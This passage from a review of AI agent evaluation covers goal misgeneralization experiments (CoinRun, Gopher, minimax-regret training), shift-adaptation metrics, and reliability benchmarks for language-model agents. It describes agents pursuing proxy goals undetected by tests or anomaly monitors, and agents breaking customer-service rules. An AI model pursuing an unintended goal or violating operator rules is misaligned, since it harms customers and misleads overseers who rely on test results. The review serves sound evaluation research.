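| Second booking | 7 | 1 | Day | −12 | 2 |
| New choice | 4 | 0 | Day | −4 (best) | 4 |
| New choice | 8 | 0 | Night | −11 | 10 (best) |

On both past occasions only one flight was non-stop, so both rules pick the flight Alice chose. The assistant is 100% accurate in training and would remain so after a thousand more bookings of the same sort. When it then has to choose between two non-stop flights, it books the expensive night flight.

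The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test on fresh examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data. This catches an agent that has memorised its training examples, but not goal misgeneralization if the intended goal and the one the agent learned also agree on all the fresh examples. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different goal in other environments. Whether it does depends on which goal the training method favours.

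A useful test must include situations in which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the wrong one lead to different actions. Suppose that every refund request in the online shop's training tickets was justified. On those tickets, an agent that refunds only customers who are owed money behaves exactly like one that refunds anybody who asks. The two agents act differently only when a request is unjustified, so the shop should report the result on unjustified requests separately. If these make up 2% of the test, an agent that gets all of them wrong can still score 98% overall.

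Showing the agent its reward during use doesn't necessarily fix the problem either. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and lost points for mistakes. During training, a second character often demonstrated the correct order. Following this character earned no points in itself, but it helped the agent find the right spheres. When the researchers replaced it with a character that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than a random policy, even though it received its past rewards as an input and so had the information it needed to detect the mistake.

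### Training on the levels where the goals diverge

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows how rare informative situations can be before ordinary training misses them, for a known set of levels, where a level is one layout of the environment. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the highest possible true return by more than C. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is α near zero and β near one.

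Ordinary training maximises average return over the training levels, and in practice it stops at some policy within a small margin ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC of true return there. This is because a policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α at 1%, β at 100% and C at 0.5, this policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

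Their alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret. Regret in a level is

(highest possible true return in that level) − (return the agent got).

An adversary chooses the levels with the most regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent heads for the corner regardless of the cheese, its regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and large when it is elsewhere, so the adversary moves the cheese, and nobody has to know beforehand that the corner is the proxy. In the basic version of the theory, the agent observes the whole level, so some policy has zero regret on every level. Any policy within ε of that ideal has an average regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the deployment mix.

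To see how close real methods come, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze games and varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0 and 100%. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels to succeed in two of the games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that had worked in CoinRun is not a safe rule of thumb. Regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, all of them learned the true goal at 1%. The strongest method, which edited high-regret levels and had access to the best possible return in each, worked in all three games at every share above zero.

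The weaker methods still failed when distinguishing levels were very rare. One adversary could only replay levels that had already come up by chance. Another could also edit them, but in the main experiments its edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When its edits could do this, training could succeed even if the original mix had no distinguishing levels.

A different failure occurred in the game Keys and Chests, in which the agent collects keys and earns reward for opening chests. The usual levels had many chests and few keys, while the distinguishing ones had many keys and few chests. Without a solver to compute the best possible return in a level, the adversary estimated it using the highest return the agent had achieved there. But the agent rarely did well in the distinguishing levels, so the estimates were too low and made regret appear small. The editing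 adversary then did worse than ordinary random training. This is a serious limitation, because solvers are rarely available outside toy problems.

The method also assumes that developers can train the agent in the distinguishing situations and reward it correctly there. For the online shop, someone has to work out the right response to an unjustified refund request. The shop would also have to do this to test the agent, even if it never used minimax training.

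### Whether detectors of unfamiliar inputs help

If developers can't foresee every change, perhaps the agent could notice an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in CoinRun. The researchers trained one agent with the coin at the end of each level and a second with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the second chose its next move. The researchers compared methods for deciding when to ask, at equal rates of asking, over 1,000 levels.

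The first five methods made the agent ask when it was uncertain about its next action, and each measured uncertainty differently. With every method, the agent collected more coins than it did when it never asked. But it mostly asked after reaching the far wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what had changed. The agent was confident while it pursued the wrong goal and became uncertain only after reaching that goal had not ended the level.

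The researchers then tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what normal inputs look like and flags departures from them. They applied it to the screen image and to the agent's internal activations (the numbers its network computes from the image). Both versions beat the uncertainty measures, though the image version only barely. Asking for help at random moments also clearly beat the uncertainty measures and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking works because it spreads requests over the whole level, so the supervisor can steer the agent before it passes the coin. If so, much of the benefit came from having a better player take some of the moves, and little from detection.

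Members of the team later reported that a simple timer outperformed sophisticated detectors on this kind of problem. With the timer, the agent asks for help if it has worked on a level for a while without finishing it. They gave no figures, so this is weaker evidence than the published comparison. A timer also detects a mistake only after the agent has made it. That is tolerable when the agent can turn back for the coin, but it wouldn't help a shop whose agent has already paid out the refund.

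Trinh and colleagues showed that better detection was possible in principle by training two asking policies directly on the test levels, which a developer normally couldn't do. Both did far better than all the other methods. The policy that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other policy, which saw only the first agent's activations, asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. This was probably because the activations contained no usable information about the coin. Langosco and colleagues had similarly found that the coin made no discernible difference to their critic's predictions. The agent could get every point during training without locating the coin, so it had little reason to represent the coin's position. A detector that relies on an agent's activations will miss changes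 in anything those activations don't represent.

### From small trained agents to language models

If two goals lead to the same behavior on a test, the test can't show which one an agent has, whatever the agent's size. But the failure rates in these experiments can't be assumed to apply to other agents. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is in practice.

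One example involved a language model, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which a user wanted the value of an expression with two unknowns, and the model asked for both before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known, but every sample dialogue also fitted the rule "ask at least one question first". The experiment used no reward, so ambiguous examples can cause the same failure as an ambiguous reward.

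It is harder to separate skill from goal in a language-model agent, because a complicated task can go wrong in many ways. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test that compares two explanations of a path τ through the environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ over goals R of p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ over fixed rules d of p(τ | d) × prior(d)

One definition of goal misgeneralization compares two probabilities for the path a system takes. The first is the probability of that path if the system is pursuing a goal, averaged over all candidate goals. The second is its probability if the system is following some fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the first is larger on average but the true reward is low. In a 20 × 20 grid, a path that led efficiently to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent, compared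 with about 7% for a path that wandered. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures goal-directedness relative to capability, so a model loses points for failing to use an ability it has, not for lacking the ability. Across four tasks, most of the tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed. A low score could mean that the model was pursuing something else or just not trying very hard. To tell which, an evaluator needs to specify a rival goal and test the model in situations where the two goals call for different actions.

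*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, in situations of this kind. The model had to cross a grid to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. It reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs, so the success rate alone would have shown almost no sign of the model's attraction to the key. Nobody had rewarded this model for collecting keys in the grid. The researchers conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress from its training data, which would make the rival goal much harder to trace than in CoinRun.

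They also tested whether the model made mistakes because it represented the grid inaccurately. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations, then compared the model's moves with that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal. The percentage is probably inflated, because there are only four possible moves and some will match a wrong map by chance. The reconstruction was also only about 70 to 75% accurate, and altering the activations did not reliably change the model's behaviour, so it remains unproven that errors in the map caused the mistakes.

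Developers train language models in several stages, and a goal learned in one stage might survive the next. Brown and Young (2026) studied this with 108 small maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent learned to reach one coloured shape, and most then learned to reach a second. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, nearly all of them new to it. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single ranking of objects for each agent correctly predicted which of the two it would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained directly. After the second stage, agents were still drawn to features of the first goal, even when those features played no part in the second goal.

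These agents generally followed shape more than colour, but the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line had followed colour. The objects and mazes differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a developer couldn't have used either experiment to predict the other's result. The finding that early goals persist is more useful to an evaluator, though the evidence so far comes from small networks in mazes. If it also holds for language models, a developer who retrains a support agent to refuse unjustified refunds should test it again on tickets where its old and new goals conflict, including kinds of ticket the retraining didn't cover.

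## Experiments in environments that change while the agent works

In the coin and cheese experiments, the agents had finished learning before the researchers moved anything, and each test level kept the same rules until the run ended. Conditions can change while a support agent is working, as when the shop changes its refund rules or a customer wants something new halfway through a conversation. An evaluator then needs to know how far performance drops, how fast it recovers and the level at which it settles, but a single success rate combines all three.

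### Five things that can change, and when

Wibowo and colleagues divide one step of an agent's work into five parts. The environment is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent earns a reward r. The probability of the whole step is

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

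where the bar means "given". A separate rule generates each factor, and a distribution shift is a change in at least one of these rules. The first factor matters only at the start of an episode (one attempt at the task), because every later state follows from the step before it. The table gives an example of each change for the online shop, next to the change that Wibowo and colleagues made in an experiment described below.

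| What changes | In the shop | In the grid experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | More conversations start with a disputed charge | The agent starts on the right side instead of at the bottom |
| Observation | The order page leaves out tax, though customers pay the same | The agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions |
| Execution of the policy | The shop runs a compressed copy of the same model | The computer rounds the numbers behind each choice of action |
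| Transition dynamics | Refunds now wait for a manager's approval | Obstacles that stood still now move one cell per step |
| Reward | The owner starts to count repeat contacts as failures | Reaching the target earns 1 instead of 10, and each move costs more |

Each of these changes can happen under any of three regimes: before deployment, during operation, or both.

An environment can look different at every step without shifting. If obstacles have always moved one cell at a time under a fixed rule, the agent sees a new arrangement each time, but the environment shifts only when someone replaces the rule. The environment also hasn't shifted if the agent visits new places because it has learned a better route.

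The reverse can also happen. Suppose an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Then somebody reduces left starts to 30% and mirrors the camera. The agent still sees "left" in 70% of starts, so a monitor that checks only its first observations detects no change, even though two of the five rules have changed. The agent can discover the problem only by moving and seeing itself go the wrong way.

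### Regret and recovery

The usual theoretical measure for a changing environment is dynamic regret. It adds up, episode by episode, how far the agent fell short of the best policy for the conditions at that moment:

dynamic regret = Σ over episodes t of [best possible expected reward in t − agent's expected reward in t]

Static regret, an older measure, compares the agent with the one fixed policy that does best over the whole period. This standard can be much too easy to meet. If one answer is right for the first 500 episodes and the opposite answer is right for the next 500, no fixed policy is right more than half the time. An agent that never changes its answer then has a static regret of zero but a dynamic regret of 500.

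To calculate dynamic regret, experimenters need to know the best possible reward after every change. They can calculate that for a small grid, but a shop can't calculate it for its customers. Dynamic regret also depends on how many episodes the experimenter counts. Suppose agents A and B both succeed 80% of the time before a shift, and 80% is still the best possible rate afterwards. A falls to 40% and climbs evenly back to 80% over 200 episodes. B drops to 60% and stays there. The table below includes the shift adaptation score (SAS), a measure that Wibowo and colleagues propose, calculated here with a recovery target of 80%.

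| Episodes counted | Average success, A / B | Dynamic regret, A / B | SAS, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 / 0.60 | 30 / 20 | 0.45 / 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 40 / 40 | 0.65 / 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 / 0.60 | 40 / 200 | 0.77 / 0.45 |

B has the higher average success over 100 episodes, the two tie over 200, and A is far ahead over 1,000. Dynamic regret ranks them the same way, because it compares both agents with the same ideal. Success should therefore be averaged over the time that the new conditions are likely to last. A shop that changes its rules every 100 tickets should prefer B, and one that changes them once a year should prefer A, unless the early failures would do too much harm.

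To compute the SAS, an evaluator rescales performance so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best, and chooses a window of H episodes after the shift. Then

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec / H) × (1 − Δ_rec) × (1 − Z_end)]

Z_end is performance at the end of the window. Δ_rec, the recovery gain, is Z_end minus the lowest performance in the window. T_rec, the recovery time, counts the episodes from the shift until the agent has passed its lowest point and reached a chosen target. It equals H if the agent never gets there, and zero if the agent stays at or above either the target or its earlier average. Z_final combines average performance before the shift, Z_pre, with average performance after it, Z_post:

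Z_final = Z_post − [(1 − Z_post) / (2 − Z_post)] × (Z_post − Z_pre)

The numerator rewards good performance over the window and at its end. The denominator penalises slow recovery, but less so if the agent ends near the top or has climbed a long way. The allowance for climbing is questionable, because an agent can climb a long way only if it first fell a long way. It is why A's score matches B's after 100 episodes, even though B has succeeded more often and the two are performing equally well by then. Z_final also gives credit for success before the shift, so if two agents perform equally well afterwards, the one that used to be better scores higher.

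Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate damage separately from the SAS, which mostly measures what happens once the agent can learn from the new conditions. The immediate damage is performance in the first episode after the shift minus performance in the last one before it. The agent hasn't yet learned from the new conditions in that first episode, so the difference measures how well its old behaviour carries over. An owner may care more about the immediate damage when early mistakes, such as unjustified refunds, can't be undone.

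### Three learning methods in a changing grid

Wibowo and colleagues compared the five kinds of shift in one environment, a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles, where they trained agents to reach a target. They used three standard learning methods. DQN estimates the value of each action and relearns from stored experience, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly using recent attempts. Each agent trained for 250 episodes, faced one of the shifts in the first table, and kept training for another 150. The researchers ran every combination five times and also trained agents without a shift.

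Before the shift, DQN succeeded in 96% of episodes, A2C in 81% and PPO in 73%. Each cell below gives the average success rate after the shift, followed by the SAS.

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.59 / 0.57 |
| Observation | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Execution of the policy | 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
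| Transition dynamics | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 0.45 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
| Reward | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.68 / 0.54 |

DQN did best and PPO worst when the obstacles started to move, but the ranking was reversed when the agent's view shifted by one cell. An evaluator who tested only one of these changes would have recommended the wrong method for the other.

When the numbers behind the agents' choices are rounded, the two measures rank different agents first. DQN succeeded most often over the window, but PPO had the highest SAS because it was improving while DQN was getting worse. PPO's SAS was only 0.02 higher than DQN's, and Wibowo and colleagues warn that several gaps between methods are small compared with the variation across the five runs. The reversal between moving obstacles and a shifted view is much larger.

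PPO's success rate rose from 73% to 81% after the rounding, but PPO was still learning at episode 250, and the agents that faced no shift improved more. For all three methods, every shift left agents with a lower success rate than those that faced none. Comparing an agent before and after a change can therefore miss the harm if the agent was improving anyway.

Some of the settings make the results harder to interpret. The researchers set the recovery target at 90%, which A2C and PPO had not averaged even before the shift, so many of their runs count as unrecovered because they did not exceed their old performance. The figures for immediate damage are almost uninformative because each reading is a moving average over 50 episodes, which one new episode can change by at most 2 percentage points. DQN's reported drop of 0.020 when the starting position changed is the largest this method could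 register, and it means that in all five runs the first episode after the shift was a failure that replaced a success in the average.

### Customers who change their goal

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents can follow customers whose goals change during a conversation. Of its 315 tasks, 50 are in banking, 100 at an airline and 165 in retail. Each task lists the customer's goals in order, such as proving their identity, reviewing transactions and then disputing one. A language model plays the customer with one of five personalities, from polite to suspicious. The simulated customer moves to the next goal after a useful answer, after four turns on the same goal, or when the agent asks if there is anything else. The agent never sees the list and, unlike the agents in the grid, doesn't train during the test, so it has to adapt using only what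 the customer tells it.

The benchmark's success rate gives partial credit:

success rate = 0.25 × information given + 0.45 × correct actions + 0.30 × proper conduct

The recovery rate is the share of goal changes that the agent acknowledged without transferring the customer to a person, whether or not the agent achieved the new goal. Rana and colleagues also report pass^k, which normally means the probability that an agent succeeds completely in all k attempts.

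The same conversation can score very differently on these three measures. Suppose a customer returns a jacket and then asks to change the address on another order. The agent refunds the jacket and promises to update the address, but never does. If it earns half the credit in each category, its success rate is 50%. Its recovery rate is 100% because it acknowledged the new request. An agent that always behaves this way has a pass^k of zero. On the newly written airline and retail tasks, pass^k often fell to zero for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while their success rates stayed between about 40% and 60%.

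The measures also rank models differently. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of goal changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%, but Claude's success rate was higher, at 69.9% against 59.5%. The choice of weights doesn't explain this, because Claude scored higher in all three categories. The main reason is that Claude transferred the customer to a person after 19.8% of goal changes, and GPT-4o after only 7.8%. These transfers account for nearly every change from which the models failed to recover. The recovery rate on these tasks therefore mostly measures how rarely an agent asks for human help. A low rate is bad if the agent gives up on requests it could have handled, but a company may want an agent that has reached the limit of its authority to transfer the customer.

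The benchmark is weaker evidence of how much harm a goal change does. The older tasks, which Rana and colleagues adapted from an existing benchmark, also contain goal changes, so comparing them with the new tasks doesn't isolate the effect of those changes. Claude did better on the new airline tasks than on the old ones (69.9% against 60.4%). Most of the changes are also easy to notice because the customer announces them.

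The simulated customer doesn't always follow the plan. In an example conversation that Rana and colleagues print, the customer is supposed to ask for a card to be unlocked and later dispute a charge, but makes both requests in the opening message. The customer later asks about wire transfer limits, which the task never mentions. Some of the published figures also conflict. The main results list a 79.6% success rate for Claude on new retail tasks, but the appendix lists 61.6% for those tasks and 79.6% for the old ones. In the paper's headline comparison, Gemini recovers from only 48.6% of goal changes on the new airline tasks, but according to the appendix, the team ran out of credits to assess this.

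### Robots that meet a change before or during a task

A change can affect an agent quite differently depending on whether it is present from the start or occurs during the task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) compares the two cases for robot arms in simulation. It builds on LIBERO, a popular set of tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, on which many robots now score above 90%. The researchers tested 17 robot policies on eight tasks, with 22 changes made before the robot moved and 20 made while it was working.

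Success on the unchanged tasks ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Average success ranged from 33.9% to 71.2% under the fixed changes and from 35.3% to 81.8% under the mid-task changes. Some policies also ranked differently once conditions changed. A policy called FastWAM scored higher than another called π0.5 on the unchanged tasks (97.8% against 93.3%), but lower under the fixed changes (55.9% against 66.7%) and the mid-task changes (70.1% against 73.8%).

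*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests several changes both before the task starts and while the robot is working. When the researchers moved the object's destination before the start, a policy called LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time, but when they moved it during the task, success fell to 29.2%. On one of the four groups of tasks, it fell from 95% to zero. Camera changes had the opposite effect, with 6.3% success when the change came before the start and 60.8% when it came during the task. A possible reason is that moving the destination spoils a plan the robot is already carrying out, while a late camera change leaves it some time to work with a normal view. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* doesn't test this explanation, but the results show that a test with changes made before the start can either underestimate or overestimate how well a robot handles changes during the task.

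For five of the policies, the researchers also varied what the robot did after a mid-task change. Pausing before continuing raised average success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of them and lowered it by 16 points for the fifth. Replaying the actions from an undisturbed run lowered average success for all five. Recovery therefore depends on both the policy and the control rule around it, just as a language-model agent's score depends on its harness.

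### Why robustness to one shift doesn't support a general claim

A method often withstands a change by relying on something that the change does not affect. A robot that has learned to ignore colour will cope with a repainted table, but this doesn't help it when the camera moves. Wibowo and colleagues found this pattern in published results for a simulated robot hand. Two methods, PIE-G and SGQN, succeeded in somewhat under 90% of attempts in training. After a large change in colours, PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time and SGQN 32%. After a large change in camera view, PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%.

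An agent can handle one change to a part of the environment and fail on another change to the same part, so a claim of robustness should name the specific change. In a driving simulator, weather and road layout both belong to the initial state. A method called SVEA scored 98 in mildly altered weather, above its training score of about 90, but only 3.3 on unfamiliar road layouts. Calling SVEA "robust to changes in the initial state" would be accurate for the weather test but badly wrong for road layouts.

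Training a robot on several kinds of change at once can raise its average success without making it robust in general. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that training π0.5 on ten demonstrations of each of eight tasks raised its average success on other tasks, across five kinds of change, from 47.9% to 70.1%. About 15 of those 22 points came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. When the camera was changed, the retrained robot still succeeded only 20.8% of the time.

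Robot policies that handle two changes separately may fail when both occur together. In one test, five policies succeeded between 70% and 88% of the time under one fixed change, and between 87% and 99% under another. If the two changes had caused failures independently, success under both would have been between about 63% and 87%, but it was between 9% and 13%. The gap suggests that the changes interact, but the combination may have made seven of the test's eight tasks impossible. All five results are close to one in eight, as they would be if every policy could do the same one task and none could do the other seven. An evaluator should check that each task can still be done under both changes before attributing the failures to the policies.

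The experimenters in all these studies knew what they had changed. Someone running a deployed agent may see only that it succeeds less often, and Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to find the cause. If the shop's agent starts to resolve fewer tickets in March, the cause could be new kinds of complaint, a slower refund system or a compressed model. Until the owner knows which, she can't tell whether any of the agent's earlier robustness tests apply.

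## Repeated and perturbed runs of language-model agents

The shop's agent could resolve fewer tickets in March even if nothing has changed. An agent built on a language model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, because the model usually picks each word at random from a list of probable ones. Developers can set the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it take the most probable word every time, but some variation remains. Rounding errors vary with how many other requests the provider's computers are handling, and they can change which word the model picks. One different word early in a run can lead to a different tool call and result. A test that runs each task once can't show which results could differ in another run.

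### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A always solves the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, while agent B solves each of the ten with probability 0.8. Both average 80%. To tell them apart, an evaluator can run each task k times and compute two more metrics. If p is the agent's probability of solving a given task and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

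pass^k = average over tasks of p^k

The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. The table also includes outcome consistency, defined in the next part of this section.

| Metric | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

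A programmer who can check the results should prefer B. She can run it five times and keep a version that passes her tests, which almost always exists. The shop gets only one attempt per customer, and over 100 varied tickets both agents leave about 20 unsolved. But A fails only on the same two kinds of ticket, so the owner can identify those tickets and send them to her staff, whereas B could fail on any ticket. If five customers report the same double charge, B handles all five correctly only a third of the time, and the customers it fails can fairly complain that others got refunds.

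Estimating pass^k reliably takes more than k runs per task. The unbiased estimate for a task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. The estimate of pass^5 from the same runs is zero, although the agent may well succeed in all of another five runs.

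### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) identifies four concerns that recur when engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar fields assess their systems. It turns these concerns into twelve metrics for agents, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
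| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task agree on success or failure |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same sequence |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy kept when tools time out or return errors |
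| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when data and tool formats change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy kept when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close confidence comes to the result of each task |
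| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs that break no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when the agent does break a rule |

Outcome consistency uses p̂, the share of a task's runs that succeeded:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 to the consistency score if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly. Because of a statistical error, the preprint gave 0 to every task with mixed results, even one the agent solved four times out of five. Its consistency figures therefore aren't comparable with the corrected ones used here.

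The corrected metric still makes agents look steadier than they are when there are few runs, because a few runs can all have the same outcome by chance. Agent B's true value is 0.36, but it would score 0.49 on average with five runs and 0.57 with three.

All three robustness metrics use the same ratio:

robustness = accuracy under the change / accuracy without it, capped at 1

If an agent's success rate drops from 80% to 72% when conditions change, the ratio of the new rate to the old one is 0.9. The ratio compares averages, so it can stay at 1 even if the agent starts failing some tasks and succeeding at as many others.

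For predictability, the agent states after each task how confident it is of having succeeded. The evaluator sorts the tasks into bins by stated confidence and computes

calibration = 1 − Σ over bins of (share of tasks in the bin) × |success rate − average confidence|

discrimination = share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident of the success

An agent that states its confidence at random scores about 0.5 on discrimination. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. The first always states 70% confidence, so its calibration is a perfect 1, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the failures. The second states 95% for every success and 30% for every failure. Its calibration is lower, at 0.88, but its confidence separates successes from failures perfectly, so the shop could pass every low-confidence ticket to a person. The Brier score,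 which here is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure), is higher for the second, more useful agent, at 0.97 against 0.79. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use it alone as the overall predictability score.

The safety score is the complement of a standard risk formula, probability times severity:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those runs)

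Each run that breaks a rule is given the weight of its worst violation, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64.1% of its customer-service runs, and those runs had an average severity of 0.70, according to Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.641 × 0.70 = 0.55.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness but leaves out safety. Rabanser and colleagues argue that severe violations are rare, so good scores on the other measures would hide them, and that an owner should treat safety as a hard requirement. That is a good reason to score safety separately, but the safety score is also an average, so an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does the worst possible harm in the other 1% scores 0.99. The owner also needs a limit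 on the number of severe violations.

### How the study disturbed the agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. The researchers used the 165 questions in its validation set. From τ-bench they used only the 26 airline tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors. They planned to run each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

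GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each task to test robustness to wording, using the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. In τ-bench, the simulated customer also used this style for the rest of the conversation.

They gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing in one of seven ways. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, refusals for too many requests 20% and lost connections 15%. The rest were incomplete, garbled or empty replies.

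They also changed the format of the tools and their data without changing the content. A field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", a departure at 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and an extra layer of labels enclosed the whole reply. The agent's tool descriptions included the new names, so it had the information it needed to adapt.

### Accuracy rose more than reliability

The research group's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), averages results from the two benchmarks. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, solved 16.7% of tasks and had an overall reliability score of 0.69. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved 71.1% and had a reliability score of 0.84. The highest reliability score of any agent was 0.87.

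Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only a little over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The average score rose by 0.15, but whether that is a small gain depends on the scale. Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.92 on robustness, so that component had little room to improve. Almost the whole gain came from predictability, which rose from 0.43 to 0.82. Consistency stayed at 0.72, although it had plenty of room to improve.

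Comparing GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models released about four months apart, shows which parts changed. The GAIA figures come from Princeton HAL's GAIA leaderboard, *Benchmark*, and the τ-bench figures come from its pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Metric | GAIA, GPT-5.2 / GPT-5.5 | τ-bench, GPT-5.2 / GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% / 62.8% | 60.3% / 79.5% |
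| Outcome consistency | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.83 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.62 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Robustness to paraphrases | 0.73 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.89 |

On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled while outcome consistency barely changed. GPT-5.5 was more consistent in which actions it chose (0.71) than in their order (0.53). Most other agents showed the same pattern, which Rabanser and colleagues interpret as a sign of unstable planning. This inconsistency matters more to an auditor who has to follow what an agent did than to a customer who only wants the right answer.

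The τ-bench scores fit three runs per task rather than the planned five. With three runs, the scores imply that GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks every time and 23 or 24 at least once. Its 79.5% average therefore lies between a pass^3 of about 70% and a pass@3 of about 90%. Using fewer runs also inflates outcome consistency, which may explain part of τ-bench's apparent advantage over GAIA on that measure.

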